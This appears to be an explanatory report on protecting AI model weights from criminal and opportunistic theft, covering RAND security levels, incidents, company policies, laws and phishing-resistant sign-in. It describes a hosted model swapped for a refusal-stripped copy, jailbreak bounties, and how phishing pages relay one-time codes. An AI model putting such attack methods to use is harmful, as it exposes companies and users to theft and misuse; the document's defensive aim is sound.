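# Baseline protection of AI model weights against criminals and opportunistic attackers

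## What is being protected, and from whom?

An AI model like the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a set of very large files full of numbers. During training, a computer processes an enormous amount of text and other data, repeatedly adjusting each number slightly until the model's predictions become good. The finished numbers are called the model's weights. Companies that sell access to leading models keep the weights on servers they control. Customers send in questions and get answers back without ever holding the files.

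Baseline protection means using ordinary security controls to protect model weights from theft by criminals and opportunistic attackers. These controls include strong sign-in, restricted storage, access logs, regular patching and outside audits. Most companies with valuable assets use some version of them. Model weights are an unusual asset, though, because a thief gains so much from a single copy.

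### What a copy of the weights is worth

Each weight typically takes a byte or two, so half a trillion weights at two bytes each fill one terabyte. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) put the leading models of that time in the range of terabytes and expected them to grow. Copying a terabyte takes a little over two hours at a steady one gigabit per second, and most of a day at a tenth of that speed. The size slows a thief down and gives the owner a chance to notice, but theft is still feasible.

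The weights are worth stealing because they hold the result of everything the developer paid for. Nevo and colleagues cite reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. They estimate that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Both models are old now, but training a model still costs far more than generating an answer with it. Someone who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.

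To use the stolen files, a thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, the design that fixes how the numbers fit together and in what order the computer uses them. Nevo and colleagues think that keeping the architecture secret is unlikely to work as a second line of defence. The architecture is a small piece of information that many researchers and engineers have to know, and one of them could memorise it and leak it. A thief might also work it out from the structure of the weights.

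With those things in hand, the thief can run the model outside the owner's control. Many of the owner's safeguards, such as account bans, filters on questions and answers, and monitoring of requests, sit around the model and are not part of the stolen files. Developers train refusals into the model itself, however, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, notes that many safeguards reside in the weights. A stolen copy would therefore still have its refusals, though the thief may be able to remove them.

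In November 2026, Prime Intellect, which sells access to openly published models, disclosed that an intruder had replaced the DeepSeek model on one of its services with an altered copy for 53 hours, as Faisal reported in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (2026). The copy came from publicly available weights that someone had edited to suppress refusals. When Prime Intellect tested it, the model refused almost nothing, and its scores on two capability tests were unchanged. Nobody stole any weights, since anyone could download them. But a thief who had a closed model's weights would be in the same position as the person who edited these, with no obvious reason to expect a worse result.

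The owner also cannot get the stolen copy back. A company can cancel a stolen password within minutes of learning about the theft, but stolen weights keep working, and whoever holds them can pass them to others. Nevo and colleagues observe that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once the model is public. An owner can still plan for the harm after a theft, but almost all the useful security work has to happen before the copying finishes.

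### Three classes of attacker

How much security model weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and people from the leading AI companies. They sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) by the skill, time and money behind them, and defined five security levels (SLs), each meant to withstand attacks in the class with the same number. The top two classes cover state operations with budgets of up to $10 million and $1 billion respectively, and the lower three cover nearly all other attackers.

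| Class of attack | Defining resources | Matching level | RAND's definition of a system at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise, several days, up to $1,000, no existing infrastructure or access | SL1 | "can likely thwart amateur attempts" |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, personal attack infrastructure, no existing access | SL2 | "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" |
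| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, major attack infrastructure; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | SL3 | "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" |

The classes describe operations, so the same people can move between them. A capable criminal group counts as OC2 when it makes a low-priority attempt on a company, and as OC3 when it spends months targeting that company. The numbers that define the classes are thresholds along a continuum, so an attack with a budget of $50,000 doesn't fit neatly into either class.

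The definitions of the security levels use "likely" without giving a percentage. SL2 covers only "most" attacks that involve moderate effort or have no particular target. Nevo and colleagues consider SL1 too weak to protect reliably against any but the most trivial attackers. They also note that SL2's threat model leaves out insiders, whom they count among the biggest risks for a system at that level.

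SL1 and SL2 together make up the baseline, so its stated aim does not extend to a professional criminal group that has chosen its target. Such a group belongs to OC3, the next category above OC2. It has a hundred times the budget, and several years' worth of labour spread over ten people rather than a few weeks of one person's time. A company could meet every SL2 requirement and still have no assurance from RAND's scheme that it could stop one. Whether the controls would do so anyway is an empirical question that depends on how each of them works and fails.

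Insiders fit awkwardly into OC3 alongside criminal gangs. A disgruntled researcher has no attack infrastructure and may know little about hacking, but has a working account and perhaps a legitimate reason to access the weights. Nevo and colleagues group the two because defending against either takes a comparable investment. They concede that the necessary measures only partly overlap, so a company may be well defended against a gang abroad but badly exposed to one of its own employees.

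Criminals already make money from other people's access to models. Google's incident responders described a run of cases in 2026 in which gangs took over companies' paid accounts with AI providers and resold access to them, as Greig reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). The fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and totalled $1 million at some organisations before the victim cut off access. These cases are evidence of demand for access to models, but they also suggest why an ordinary gang might not bother with weights. A hijacked account lets the gang use a strong model without moving a terabyte of data or paying for hardware. The weights appeal more to a group that wants to use the model without its owner's oversight, or wants something to sell or hold to ransom.

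### The stages of an intrusion

An outside attacker rarely enters a system close to where the weights are stored. Nevo and colleagues describe the attacker's task as breaching a system's defences to "reach, gain access to, and exfiltrate model weights". In practice, this usually involves three stages: getting in, expanding access, and exfiltration, which means copying the data out without permission.

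Authentication means checking that a person or program is who or what it claims to be. Authorisation means deciding what that person or program may then do. A credential is what a person or program presents to pass the authentication check, such as a password, a physical key, or a secret string that one program sends to another. Phishing means tricking people, usually with a fake message or sign-in page, into handing over a credential or approving access for the attacker.

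An attacker can first get in by phishing an employee, using a password leaked elsewhere, or exploiting an unpatched flaw in an internet-facing machine. This often gives access only to a laptop or account that has nothing to do with the model. Widening that access is slower. The attacker finds more credentials on the first machine, uses them to sign in to others, and gains the rights of an administrator or of a program that can read the weights. Exfiltration comes last, and the size of the weights makes it harder. An insider may skip the first stage and much of the second.

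The second of two breaches at Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, went through all three stages in quick succession. On October 23, 2026, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted the company's research and development machines. The next day, according to Fireworks's account as reported by Greig, they reached those machines through the provider, not through Fireworks's own sign-in, and ran an unauthorised program there. They took internal data, billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data".

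RAND's experts also estimated how likely individual steps are to succeed against an average technology company with protections at about SL1. For social engineering, which includes phishing, they gave an OC1 operation a 40 to 60 percent chance, OC2 60 to 80 percent, and OC3 more than 80 percent. For widening access after entry, the estimates were 20 to 40 percent, 40 to 60 percent, and more than 80 percent, respectively. The classes differ more sharply in their chances of finding and exploiting a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about, with estimates of at most 20 percent for OC1, 20 to 40 percent for OC2, and 60 to 80 percent for OC3.

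These percentages are rounded averages of expert opinion, and each describes the most able attacker in its class. Success means completing a step that brings the attacker closer to the weights, so the percentages are not the odds of a completed theft. Multiplying them would not give those odds either, because the steps depend on each other. The estimates are for a company at SL1, and the additional controls of SL2 should lower them. Even so, the experts evidently did not expect minimal protection to delay a syndicate for long at either early stage.

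### The public record on weight theft

Distilling a model is different from stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers without accessing the stronger model's files. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

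Published statements about actual weight theft seem to contradict each other. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues had already counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably a second.

Both statements can be true because Bengio and colleagues treat leakage and theft as separate things. The cases RAND counted were leaks of a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Meta had been giving its weights to researchers who applied for them, and copies then appeared on the open internet. Mistral's chief executive attributed its leak to an employee of a customer with early access. Neither account involves a break-in. In both, the developer had chosen to share the files, which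 then spread further than it intended.

The owner cannot recall a leaked model any more than a stolen one, but the distinction matters a good deal for judging security controls. A leak of that sort is evidence about whom a company trusts with copies, but almost no evidence about whether its sign-in controls or patching would stop an intruder.

Several incidents in 2026 came closer to AI companies' weights, but none was a confirmed theft of a leading model. Anthropic exposed 500,000 lines of code from Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). In May, criminals put about five gigabytes of Mistral's internal code up for sale at around $25,000, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. Five gigabytes is a two-hundredth of a terabyte, so code is much easier to carry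 off than weights. In April, a small group reportedly used Anthropic's Claude Mythos model without permission, partly through a member who worked for one of the company's contractors. Fortune (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, describes use of the model but no copying of its files. In July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an intruder had accessed internal datasets and credentials.

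The Fireworks breach is the least clear case, because "other AI-related data" could include weights and Greig gives no further detail. Even if weights were copied, they may not have been secret, since at least some of the models Fireworks runs are open-weight models that anyone can download.

This record is more reassuring about criminals than about governments. Nevo and colleagues warn that the publicly known attacks are only a subset of the real ones, and many of the national security experts they spoke to said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A gang that wants a ransom or a buyer, by contrast, has to tell somebody what it holds, as Mistral's intruders did. The record is still weak evidence about gangs, because a victim may pay quietly, a sale may stay private, and nobody has published a count of how many professional groups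 have seriously tried to take a leading model's weights. It would look much the same whether the controls were working well or no capable gang had yet thought the effort worthwhile.

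## Which baseline controls are expected, and who expects them?

The most detailed public list of baseline controls for model weights is in the RAND study that defined the security levels. Anthropic has used a similar list in its policy, and several governments have since written rules or guidance that cover some of the same controls. These documents differ considerably in how specific they are and whether they are binding.

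### How RAND chose the controls

Nevo and colleagues first identified possible attacks, then worked out defences against them. They listed 38 ways an attacker might get at model weights, which they call attack vectors, including tricking an employee, exploiting a flaw that already has a patch, and carrying out an armed break-in. In most cases they included a vector only if they could find evidence that it had worked against a real system. The exceptions were some AI-specific attacks that most of the experts who commented thought new but likely, and a few advanced attacks that several experts vouched for without public evidence.

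The experts then scored how feasible each vector is for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The percentages quoted earlier for phishing and zero-days are these scores expressed as chances of success. A score of 1 means a chance of at most 20 percent. A defence against a particular vector went into the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on that vector.

RAND follows this rule only partly for zero-days. Professional opportunists (OC2) scored above 1 for finding and exploiting one and amateurs (OC1) did not, so by the rule, defences against zero-days should start at SL2. Some SL2 measures do help, such as searching the company's own systems for flaws instead of waiting for a vendor's patch. But RAND does not assume that attackers may have zero-days until SL3, where it also asks for two independent layers of security. The researchers used the scores as a starting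 point and adjusted the lists over several rounds of consultation, partly so that one control could back up another.

The scores also rest on less input than a panel of 32 might suggest. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and the researchers encouraged them to concentrate on estimates they thought were wrong. Fourteen of the 32 worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in senior security roles, while only two specialized in insider threats. People who run security at these companies know what is practical there, but they also have an interest in how much security is considered enough.

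The experts largely agreed about what belongs in SL1 and SL2. At SL3 they disagreed over details, and at the top two levels some doubted that any system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states. They agreed less about which measures matter most, so the lists are little help to a company that can afford only half the measures. Expert agreement is also weaker evidence than a comparison of companies with and without the controls, which RAND's study doesn't include.

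Nevo and colleagues describe the lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Each list is an estimate of the minimum for a system at that level, and a company may reach the same goal in a different way. RAND did not set up a process for certifying companies at SL2, so a company that says it has reached SL2 may be reporting only its own judgement.

### The two lists side by side

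SL2 includes everything in SL1. The table shows what each level expects in the main families of controls.

| Control family | SL1 | What SL2 adds or tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Weight storage | Mainly in ordinary cloud data centres, with encryption on a best-effort basis | Only on servers, never on laptops; stronger encryption; control over copies |
| Access to weights | Relevant groups of employees | Relevant employees only, from the internal network or a secure remote connection |
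| Access records | Which account reached the weights, and when | All sensitive interactions, in a store that does not allow edits |
| Sign-in | Password plus a text message or app code | A physical security key for sensitive access |
| Software updates | Two weeks for company devices, or a month in difficult cases | Seven days for personal devices, 21 for production systems |
| Devices | One user per device, antivirus software, screen locks | Disk encryption, an inventory of every device, remote deactivation |
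| Offices | No specific measure | Cameras, alarms, guards, visitor records, shredding |
| Vendors | A check on the reputation of important software | Security review of every new vendor |
| Staff | Security training on joining | Regular mandatory training and practice phishing attacks |
| Testing | Internal review at least once a year | Outside penetration test and a bug bounty |
| Incident response | Basic capability, possibly one person | Qualified team on call at all hours |

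SL2 also has two measures specific to AI models: adding secret text before each user's request, and training the model on known attacks. RAND considers these less reliable than most of the others.

Most of the table would look familiar to a security manager at a bank or a software company. RAND advises companies at these levels to rely on existing security products, because a home-made sign-in system is more likely to introduce new flaws than to fix known ones. A company also gets part of the baseline by renting space from a standard cloud provider, which already guards its data centres.

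The hard part of SL2 is applying the controls everywhere. RAND says the most important concern at this level is leaving no "blind spots". Many of the attack vectors are separate routes to the same files, so strengthening the defenses on one does not make up for a gap on another. If a researcher has left a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, an attacker can steal that copy without having to get past the security keys that protect the first.

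### Devices, offices and vendors

A managed device is a laptop or phone whose settings the company controls from a central system. At SL1, each employee has a device that nobody else uses. It is recent enough to contain hardware that checks whether someone has tampered with its startup software, and its screen locks after a short period, such as 60 seconds. SL2 adds an inventory, so the security team can see every device on the network and find any with an unencrypted disk or no multi-factor authentication. Each device also needs monitoring software before it can join the internal network.

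Disk encryption scrambles everything on a device's drive with a key that only the right person or hardware can unlock, so someone who steals a laptop that is switched off gets unreadable data. It doesn't protect against malicious software on a machine already in use, because the operating system decrypts files for any program running with the user's rights. SL2 therefore pairs encryption with quick reporting. RAND wants it to be "very easy and blameless" to report a lost device, since an employee who fears punishment may spend a day looking for the laptop before telling anyone.

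These controls cover only the machines that the company knows about. The attackers who breached LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years, according to RAND's summary. A complete inventory of company laptops would not have listed that computer. SL2's rule that a device must have monitoring software before it connects could have kept the computer off the internal network, but only if the company enforced the rule for people working from home.

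Office security matters mostly because it protects devices and network connections. Under SL2 the weights are never stored on laptops, so a burglar in the office cannot take them directly, but might steal a signed-in machine or plant a malicious device. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer, which is why SL2 training tells staff never to plug in an untrusted cable. The other measures are conventional. The landlord may run the cameras, alarms and guards, but the company should own the card readers for its secure areas, log and restrict visitors, and shred printed work.

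Vendors are harder to control because the company depends on their decisions. Under SL1, the company need only check whether trusted organisations already use an important piece of software. Under SL2, the security team reviews every new vendor and supplier, whose security must comply with the company's own requirements. A review at the start of a contract can rule out a careless supplier, but it cannot prevent a later break-in at an approved one. An intruder who gets in that way may never go through the customer's own sign-in, as happened to Fireworks in October 2026.

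### Testing and incident response

In a penetration test, a company pays security specialists to attack its systems and report how far they got. At SL1, the company's own staff look for weaknesses at least once a year. At SL2, an accredited outside organisation must review and test the system before anyone treats it as secure. Outsiders are useful because they don't share the builders' assumptions about which parts are safe.

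These tests should be fairly informative about opportunistic attackers. RAND notes that criminals regularly use the same toolkits as professional testers, such as Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, which let people with very little expertise probe a system for a wide range of known flaws. If a competent tester with those tools finds nothing, an amateur with the same tools probably won't either. The result is weaker evidence about a group that can spend months on one company. It also becomes outdated quickly because AI companies keep changing their systems. The SL2 list gives no interval for repeating the outside test.

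A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay people who find flaws and report them privately. It brings in far more people than a company could hire, but they mostly examine what they can reach from outside, such as websites and public interfaces, so a badly configured server deep inside the network may get no attention. RAND puts bug bounties on the SL2 list without saying what they should cover or how much they should pay. AI companies also run bounties for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a bounty of this kind. It can improve the filters around a model, but it doesn't test whether someone could copy the weights.

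Incident response is what a company does once it suspects a break-in. SL1 requires the ability to detect, contain and recover from a "rudimentary breach", then examine the logs, find the flaw and close it. The security team "may be a single person". SL2 requires a qualified team of employees or contractors, on call 24 hours a day, with a budget and agreed procedures. The company should also report severe breaches, even suspected ones, to law enforcement and anyone affected.

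The difference in working hours could decide whether a theft succeeds. Over a steady connection of one gigabit per second, an intruder could copy about 3.6 terabytes while a lone security officer sleeps for eight hours. In the morning, the officer could block further access but could not get the stolen copies back. A team on call at night has a chance to cut the connection during the theft, if something alerts it. SL2 sets no deadline for responding to an alert, so two companies could both meet the requirement even if one responds hours later than the other.

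### What SL2 leaves out

When RAND warns that SL2 leaves out insiders, it means employees who intend harm. SL2 does address people who make mistakes, who account for a large part of insider risk, through training on configuration errors and practice phishing attacks.

SL2 leaves a wide gap against malicious employees. It restricts sensitive assets to relevant staff, but this includes the full development team working on them, and the list sets no maximum number. Any of these people can sign in with a real security key from an approved device. Access records might later show who took the files, which may deter some people, but the list doesn't require a second person to approve access beforehand.

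The omission also weakens protection against outsiders. An attacker who takes over an employee's account gains that employee's access rights, and the systems holding the weights may not be able to tell the two apart. RAND observes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who can pass as insiders. SL2 leaves those measures to SL3, so it lacks some of the controls that would limit the damage after a successful phishing attack.

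### Anthropic's version of the baseline

In 2023 Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied a model's protection to how dangerous its abilities were. The policy called the levels of protection AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company's baseline was the ASL-2 Security Standard, whose stated aim was a system that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers". RAND's definition of SL2 is nearly the same but refers to *professional* opportunistic efforts.

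The lists' contents also match closely. Both include vendor reviews, visitor logs, security keys for sensitive work, regular training, disk encryption, procedures for lost devices, bug bounties and mandatory outside reviews. Both also require the company to control copies of the weights and restrict where they are stored.

ASL-2 is much less exact than RAND's SL2. It asks for "frequently managed" software updates, where RAND suggests a number of days. It mentions strong passwords without defining strength, and disk encryption without specifying a type. SL2 requires staff to use their security key again for any sensitive action if more than a short time, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last check, while ASL-2 sets no such interval. ASL-2's entry on responding to break-ins reads only "Rapid incident response protocols" and doesn't specify who must be available or when. An auditor could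 check a company against several of RAND's figures, but would first have to interpret most of ASL-2.

ASL-2 goes further than RAND's SL2 in a few places. It calls for an insider risk programme that ties access to people's jobs, whereas RAND calls for an insider threat programme only from SL3. It gives SOC 2, an outside audit of a company's controls, as an example of validation. It also requires regular reviews of vendors, while the SL2 list specifies a review only for new ones.

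Anthropic has since raised its baseline, applying its next level, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It described the new security measures as building on the controls already in place for ASL-2. At the time, the company left open returning to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the model did not need the higher level.

Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite. The version now in force, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), commits the company to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. The company may change the specific measures as long as they remain at least as robust. The policy's table of thresholds has no entry for less capable models, so the ASL-2 controls now serve mainly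 as the foundation for ASL-3.

Version 3.4 also contains recommendations for the whole industry. Under these, developers of models past the same threshold should be able to argue convincingly that neither misuse of their products nor theft of the weights makes a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic expects this to require precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control of third-party applications and software updates. It says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

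Asking a company for an argument instead of a fixed list is attractive because a list can go out of date while the company is still complying with it. However, an argument gives outsiders less to check. Anthropic acknowledges that one company's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

### Laws and official guidance

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company policies of this kind as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The two state laws adopted the idea of a published safety framework and leave most security decisions to the developer.

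SB 53, in force since January 2026, binds large developers of the most advanced models. Each must publish and follow a framework that includes its cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. The law covers insiders, which SL2 does not, but it doesn't specify how capable attackers might be or list any controls. A developer could therefore satisfy that provision by accurately describing a fairly weak system and keeping to it. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in documents separate from its scaling policy.

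New York's RAISE Act is also binding and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade news site The Paypers. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. Its final text follows California's approach, so it relies on what developers publish about themselves and sets no technical minimum such as SL2.

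The European Union goes further on both attackers and controls. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives one way to meet this duty. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the duty applies either way. Signatories must define a "security goal" that states which attackers their protections are meant to stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. An appendix lists security measures, which signatories may replace with others that achieve the same objectives. The code's goal is closer to SL3 than to the baseline because it covers insiders and isn't limited to opportunists.

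Official guidance is more useful to a company that wants a list of controls, but it is voluntary. In April 2024 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in four other countries issued *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. It is mainly for organisations running AI systems that someone else developed. Its recommendations include isolating the storage of model weights and hardening the interfaces that give access to them. It addresses malicious actors in general and does not divide them into classes as RAND does.

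The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the Secure Software Development Framework, a set of software development practices that SL2 includes by reference. A 2024 supplement for generative AI adds practices for protecting model weights from unauthorised access and modification. In December 2025, NIST also released a preliminary draft that applies its broader Cybersecurity Framework to AI. These documents list practices or outcomes and let each organisation decide which attackers it is worried about.

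Britain's government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025, with 13 principles, and the European standards body ETSI developed it into a technical standard. The code covers AI systems from design to disposal, including access control, suppliers, testing and monitoring. It is meant for all kinds of AI systems, so a company selling a small customer-service chatbot would start from the same principles as a company holding a leading model's weights. Neither company could use the principles to judge whether its defences were good enough against the criminals it was likely to face.

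## How does phishing-resistant sign-in work, and how much does it stop?

SL1 and SL2 both require multi-factor authentication (MFA), or at least two kinds of proof to sign in. At SL1, a password plus a code from a text message or app is enough, while SL2 requires a physical security key for sensitive access. For RAND, sensitive access includes reading the weights, working with code that can access them, and changing code or settings that affect the system's security.

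The keys follow standards called FIDO, short for Fast Identity Online. A company could truthfully tell a customer that its staff use MFA whether it uses codes or requires keys. But if an employee tries to sign in on a fake site, the attacker can get everything needed to enter the account when the company uses codes, and only the password when it requires keys.

### How a fake site gets past a code

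Suppose an attacker copies a company's sign-in page, puts the copy at a similar address and texts the link to staff. An employee enters a username and password on the fake page, and the attacker's software immediately enters both on the real site. The real site requires a one-time code, so the fake page prompts the employee for one. The employee types in the code from their phone, and the software passes it to the real site before it expires. Because the password and code are both correct, the real site signs the attacker in.

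A code shows that somebody had access to the phone, but not which site they typed it into. Making codes expire sooner doesn't help much against software that relays them in seconds. App codes change every 30 to 60 seconds, while a code sent by text may stay valid for hours or even days, according to a study of hijacking attempts at Google, *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019). An attacker can also receive texted codes directly by persuading a mobile company to move the employee's number to a new SIM card.

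Some apps replace the code with a prompt that asks whether the user is trying to sign in. An attacker who has the password can trigger these prompts repeatedly, hoping that the user approves one by mistake or to make the prompts stop. NIST sets the rules for signing in to US government systems in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). In the chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, NIST no longer accepts prompts that a user can simply approve. Instead, the user has to copy a number from one screen to the other. Picking the number from a short list isn't enough, because the user may guess it.

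Having employees copy a number from the sign-in page into the prompt makes an accidental approval less likely, but a fake page can still show them the number from the real site. NIST therefore does not count prompts, app codes or text messages as phishing-resistant. It reserves that term for methods that keep valid sign-in data from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant". It also classes codes sent over the telephone network as "restricted". An organisation that uses them must accept the risk, offer users an alternative and plan for when NIST stops allowing them.

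RAND and NIST also disagree about passwords. RAND's examples for the baseline include requiring numbers and capital letters and forcing a change every several months. NIST forbids both. It requires a change only when there is evidence of compromise, and it makes sites check new passwords against a list of common and leaked ones. The disagreement matters less where staff use keys, because a stolen password is then not enough to sign in.

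### What a security key does

A security key uses public-key cryptography. It creates two linked numbers, a private one that can produce digital signatures and a public one that can only check them. FIDO2, the current generation of the FIDO standards, uses these pairs to sign people in. WebAuthn is the part of FIDO2 that websites and browsers use.

1. At registration, the key creates a new pair of numbers for one site. It files the private number under the site's domain name and never releases it. The site stores the public number with the employee's account.
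2. When the employee later signs in, the site sends the browser a challenge, which is a random number that it has not used before.
3. The browser adds the page's origin, meaning the web address it is really connected to. It also checks that the page belongs to the domain whose key it is asking for. Code on the page cannot change the origin or skip this check.
4. The key looks for a private number filed under that domain. If it finds one and the employee touches the key, it signs a message that covers the challenge and the origin.
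5. The site's server checks the signature with the stored public number. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the origin is its own.

Suppose an AI company's staff sign in at login.examplelab.com. An attacker registers examplelab-login.com, copies the page and gets an employee to enter a password there. The attacker's software passes the password to the real site, receives a challenge and forwards it to the fake page, which must then get the employee's key to sign it. If the fake page requests a signature for examplelab.com, the browser refuses at step 3 because the page doesn't belong to that domain. If it requests one for its own domain, the browser allows the request, but the key has no credential for that domain, so the attempt fails at step 4.

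An employee would be safe even if they had registered the key on the fake site. The signature would come from a different private number and contain the wrong origin, so the real server would reject it at step 5. The attacker would have a working password but could not use it, even if the employee noticed nothing odd about the address.

The protection works only if the attacker cannot pass as the real domain. NIST points out that methods tied to a domain name are vulnerable if someone obtains a fraudulent certificate for that name. The smart cards that US government staff carry avoid this problem by tying the signature to one encrypted connection. NIST considers that approach more secure but accepts both as phishing-resistant. A criminal would find it much harder to get a false certificate and divert a company's traffic than to register a look-alike domain.

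A key also protects only the sign-in itself. Afterwards, the site gives the browser a session token and accepts it in place of a new sign-in, so an attacker who steals the token doesn't need the key. Frequent checks limit what the attacker can do with it. At its middle level of assurance, NIST recommends a full new sign-in at least every 24 hours and a lighter check, possibly just a password, after an hour of inactivity. SL2's fresh check of the key after about 60 seconds is far stricter, but it applies only to sensitive actions. Having to touch the key also makes it harder for malicious software on a laptop to use the key unnoticed, although the software could still wait until the employee touched it for a genuine reason.

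### Hardware keys and synced passkeys

A passkey is a FIDO credential that replaces a password. A device-bound passkey stays in one piece of hardware, such as a security key or a protected chip inside a laptop. A synced passkey is copied to cloud storage and from there to the user's other devices. Syncing is convenient because someone who loses a phone still has the passkey on a laptop. NIST's *Syncable Authenticators*, an appendix to its guidelines, describes syncing as relatively new.

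Device-bound and synced passkeys both stop look-alike sites, because the browser and server make the same checks for each. To obtain the private number of a device-bound passkey, an attacker has to take the hardware or control the machine it is connected to, whereas for a synced passkey it may be enough to break into the cloud account that holds the copies. If an employee syncs a work passkey to a personal account, the company's protection depends on how well the employee secures that account.

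NIST's three authenticator assurance levels (AALs) reflect this difference. AAL1 requires one factor. AAL2 requires two, and an application at that level must offer users a phishing-resistant option. AAL3 requires a phishing-resistant method whose private number cannot leave its hardware, which rules out synced passkeys.

| Sign-in method | Can a fake site relay it? | Another way it fails | Highest NIST level |
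|---|---|---|---|
| Password alone | Yes | Guessing, or reuse of a leaked password | AAL1 |
| Password and text code | Yes | Takeover of the phone number | AAL2, restricted |
| Password and app code | Yes | Theft of the phone | AAL2 |
| Password and phone prompt | Yes | Approval by mistake | AAL2, if the user carries a number across |
| Synced passkey | No | Break-in at the cloud account | AAL2 |
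| Hardware key with a PIN or password | No | Malicious software on the computer | AAL3 |

For SL2, RAND specifies "FIDO authentication/hardware security keys" and gives the YubiKey, a common brand, as its example. A company might argue that a synced passkey counts as "FIDO authentication". But a synced passkey would be a poor choice for access to model weights, because it gives attackers another route to them through a consumer cloud account.

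### What Google and Microsoft measured

When a sign-in looks suspicious, Google asks for further proof, which it calls a challenge. Doerfler and colleagues compared how well several types of challenge stopped real attacks on Google accounts between February and May 2018. They used separate security data to identify hijackers, then checked past records to see how often each type had kept them out. The sample was 300,000 challenges to automated bots, 50,867 to phishers, and 453 to attackers who had targeted 214 specific accounts.

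| Challenge | Bots stopped | Phishers stopped | Targeted attackers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Code from an app | 100% | 94% | Too few cases |
| Prompt on the phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | Two attempts, both stopped |

Prompts did better than text messages, probably because a prompt shows the device and location of the person signing in, while a text message shows only a code. An employee in London who sees a sign-in request from another continent has a reason to refuse it.

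The targeted attackers in the last column were not especially rich or powerful. *New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019), Google's summary of the work, describes "hack for hire" groups that charged about $750 to break into one account and might keep trying for more than a month. An amateur with RAND's OC1 budget of $1,000 could hire one. Text codes failed in nearly a quarter of the targeted challenges, which is a poor result for a method that SL1 accepts for every account.

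The perfect score for security keys is weak evidence. The margin of error is 25 percentage points for bots and 28 for phishers, which implies only about a dozen phishing attempts on accounts with keys. Even if keys failed one time in five, they would have about a 7 percent chance of stopping all twelve. The best reason to trust keys against fake sites is how they work, and Google's data are consistent with that but add little support.

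The other percentages somewhat overstate how well the defences work. An attack counted as stopped if the hijacker did not attempt the challenge, and phishers did not attempt 38 percent of the text-code challenges they faced. The results therefore depend partly on how hard attackers were trying in 2018. Most of the accounts were also consumer accounts, which usually offer a thief less than a company account.

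Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied business accounts from April to September 2022. All six authors worked at Microsoft, which sells the sign-in service they were measuring. Specialists reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity and decided which ones an intruder had entered. The researchers then scaled the result up to all accounts, using a method epidemiologists use for events people tend not to report. They estimated that intruders got into 1.0071 percent of accounts without MFA and 0.0079 percent of those with it, a reduction of 99.22 percent.

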